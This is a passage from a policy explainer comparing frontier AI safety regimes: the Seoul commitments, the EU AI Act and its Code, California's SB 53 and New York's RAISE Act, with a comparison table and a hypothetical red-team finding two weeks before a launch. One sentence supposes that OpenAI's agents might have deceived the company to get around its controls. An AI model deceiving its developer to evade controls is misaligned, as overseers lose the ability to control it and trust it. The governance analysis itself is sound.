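Most of the companies Musk wants on the calls have already made a common set of promises. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign, although DeepSeek made similar promises in China in December 2024.

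Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards were not enough to do this. That promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision two years later to drop its unconditional commitment to pause.

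The signatories also promised to work towards sharing information and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks. A safety call would be a practical way to share information. The Seoul text did not provide for inspectors or penalties, and a company that missed the Paris deadline suffered only some bad publicity.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act allows officials to take a dangerous model off the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total, or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore learn of a model months before its launch.

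The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. They also cover open-weight models, which the White House framework does not, and apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU.

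A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it concludes that the model's risks are acceptable. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the Commission, by the time it launches, or up to 15 business days later if it submits an interim version first. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. Of all the rules in these laws, this evaluator rule is the closest to a requirement for early access. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and it doesn't need the AI Office's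 permission to launch.

The Code sets these deadlines for a first report after an incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

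OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026. If Herbosch is right that the breach was reportable, the first report was due around 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public announcement.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

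### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved in it, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

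Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, notes that it protects employees who reveal serious dangers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. That deadline shortens to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

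The law defines a critical incident narrowly, mainly as one involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it to California only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. European law seems to cover such a breach more clearly.

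SB 53 can also make a developer's promises legally binding, but only those in the document the developer uses to comply. Companies often keep two safety documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its legal framework for California and its public safety summary for the EU, while its *Preparedness Framework* describes its wider practices. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than the *Preparedness Framework*'s thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the legal document, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable.

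New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature first passed a much stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

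No federal law had overridden either state's rules by early December 2026. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override one, and a single national framework has support. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes two proposals from June, OpenAI's blueprint and the bipartisan draft Great American AI Act. In a policy paper that month, Anthropic argued that Congress should replace state rules only with a federal regime at least as strict as the one the company was proposing. California's law already lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

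### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who examines the model? | When? | Who learns the result? | Who can stop a release? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety calls | Nobody; developers share what they already know | Every week or two, with urgent warnings in between | Companies on the call | The developer | No |
| Rival review | Competing developers | A week or two before launch | The developer and its reviewers; the public if a fault remains | The developer, unless a government steps in | No |
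| US government testing | CAISI and other federal offices | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Officials and the developer | Formally the developer, though officials have used requests and export controls | No, but large developers would find it hard to refuse |
| Developers' own policies | The developer, and outsiders it chooses | Before launch, and sometimes during development | Managers, then the public in a report | The developer's leaders | Only where a law requires the developer to follow them |
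| Seoul commitments | The developer, and outsiders if it wishes | Throughout the model's life | Mainly the developer; the public in general terms | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer and usually independent evaluators; the Commission if it chooses | Before and after launch | The AI Office | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The Act is; the Code is voluntary |
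| California's SB 53 | The developer, and outsiders if it wishes | Before launch | The public in summary; the state for incidents and internal use | The developer | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, and outsiders if it wishes | Before launch | The public in summary; the state for incidents | The developer | From 1 January 2027 |

### A dangerous finding two weeks before launch

Suppose a large American developer plans to launch a closed model on 19 January 2027. On 5 January, with every safeguard on, a tester gets the model to plan and carry out most of an attack on a copy of a hospital's network. The developer sells in Europe and has signed the Code. The model's training exceeded all the legal thresholds, so both state laws and the AI Act apply.

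If the tester works for the developer, the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside about the finding that week. At OpenAI, the finding would go to the Safety Advisory Group. The company has treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and its framework lets it reuse safeguards from one model to the next, so the group would mainly have to decide whether the existing safeguards had failed. If they had, the framework would require OpenAI to fix them before launch, though its leaders would decide when the fix was good enough.

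No threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would apply to the attack, but the company's separate legal framework would. Google would have to decide whether the model had reached one of Google's danger levels and, if so, whether the safety case was still adequate. SpaceXAI would have to assess the finding as both a dangerous ability and a potential for abuse. Under the Seoul commitments, all four companies would have to hold the model back if they could not reduce the risk below their own limits, but nobody would check whether they complied.

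The Seoul commitments and SB 53 differ most if managers ignore the finding. California could fine the developer for breaking its published framework if the state learned of the breach, and a worried employee could report it with legal protection from retaliation. However, the state's definition of catastrophic risk counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a person may have been directing the model in this test. The developer's framework might still cover the attack, because companies can promise more than the law requires.

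If the tester works for a competitor, Musk's plan would have the competitor report a fault to the developer, which would have two weeks to respond. OpenAI took 25 days from its first public warning about Astra to judge the safeguards adequate, so a serious fault could easily take longer to fix than the time left. Rerunning the 96 trials described earlier to check the fix would add nearly two days.

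If the developer refused to delay, its competitors could declare the model unsafe and appeal to the government. They would not have to do either, and they might spend most of the two weeks arguing about whether the attack made the model "very dangerous".

A government tester would have more influence, because officials could ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6. But the June order would not require a fix or a warning to anyone else. Officials also might not have tested the model if the developer had declined to take part.

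On a safety call, the finding would be a "capability of concern", one of the subjects on which Frontier Model Forum members have agreed to share information. The companies could add a rule requiring developers to report a new dangerous ability within a few days, without the instructions for the attack. Competitors could then try the same kind of test on their own models before 19 January.

The AI Act requires the developer to reduce the risk, and the Code allows a launch only if the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable. By launch day, the developer would have to send the AI Office a report on the model. California would also require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and New York would require it to publish comparable information. The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines would not have started, because an attack on a copy of a network harms nobody. If the developer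 judged the remaining risk acceptable, it could launch on 19 January, and officials would begin reading its report to the AI Office that day.

If criminals then used the model against a real hospital and a patient died, the Code would require the developer to report the death within ten days. New York would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, if the attack met their definitions of a critical incident. A test in early January could have prevented the death, but most of the legal duties to alert anyone begin after it has happened.

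### What would calls and early access add?

A developer can warn others faster than any of these laws requires. OpenAI did so in August, when it announced its concern about Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical ability. A safety call would not have been faster, though OpenAI could have used one to share technical details it would not want to publish. Calls would matter more when a developer wants to keep a finding quiet, provided the companies had agreed in advance on what they must report.

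Developers could also use the calls to share information that, under the law, passes only between a developer and its regulator. Californian officials will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year from 2027. Researchers might use these summaries to find trends, but they won't help a developer whose model has the same fault now.

Early access would let rivals and officials check the developer's own tests before customers can use a model. Every framework here except the EU Code lets the developer release a model without such a check. Rivals and officials could use the developer's published thresholds as the standard for their review. For example, they could have assessed whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of Critical, instead of arguing about whether it was "very dangerous", and published their answer next to OpenAI's.

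Calls and early access are easy to ignore because they carry no duty to take part and no penalty for refusing, and they give no one outside the developer the authority to delay a launch. A company could create that duty and penalty for itself. If OpenAI promised in its framework under California's SB 53 to give outside testers two weeks with every major new model, the law would require it to keep that promise. OpenAI could include competitors among the testers without making an agreement with them, which would reduce the antitrust risk.

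A $1 million fine is small compared with the value of launching two weeks early, so California's law would mostly make a broken promise public and embarrassing. The same promise in a framework under the EU Code could bind a developer more strongly, since the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its turnover for breaching the Act. The developer could still remove the promise, but in California it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
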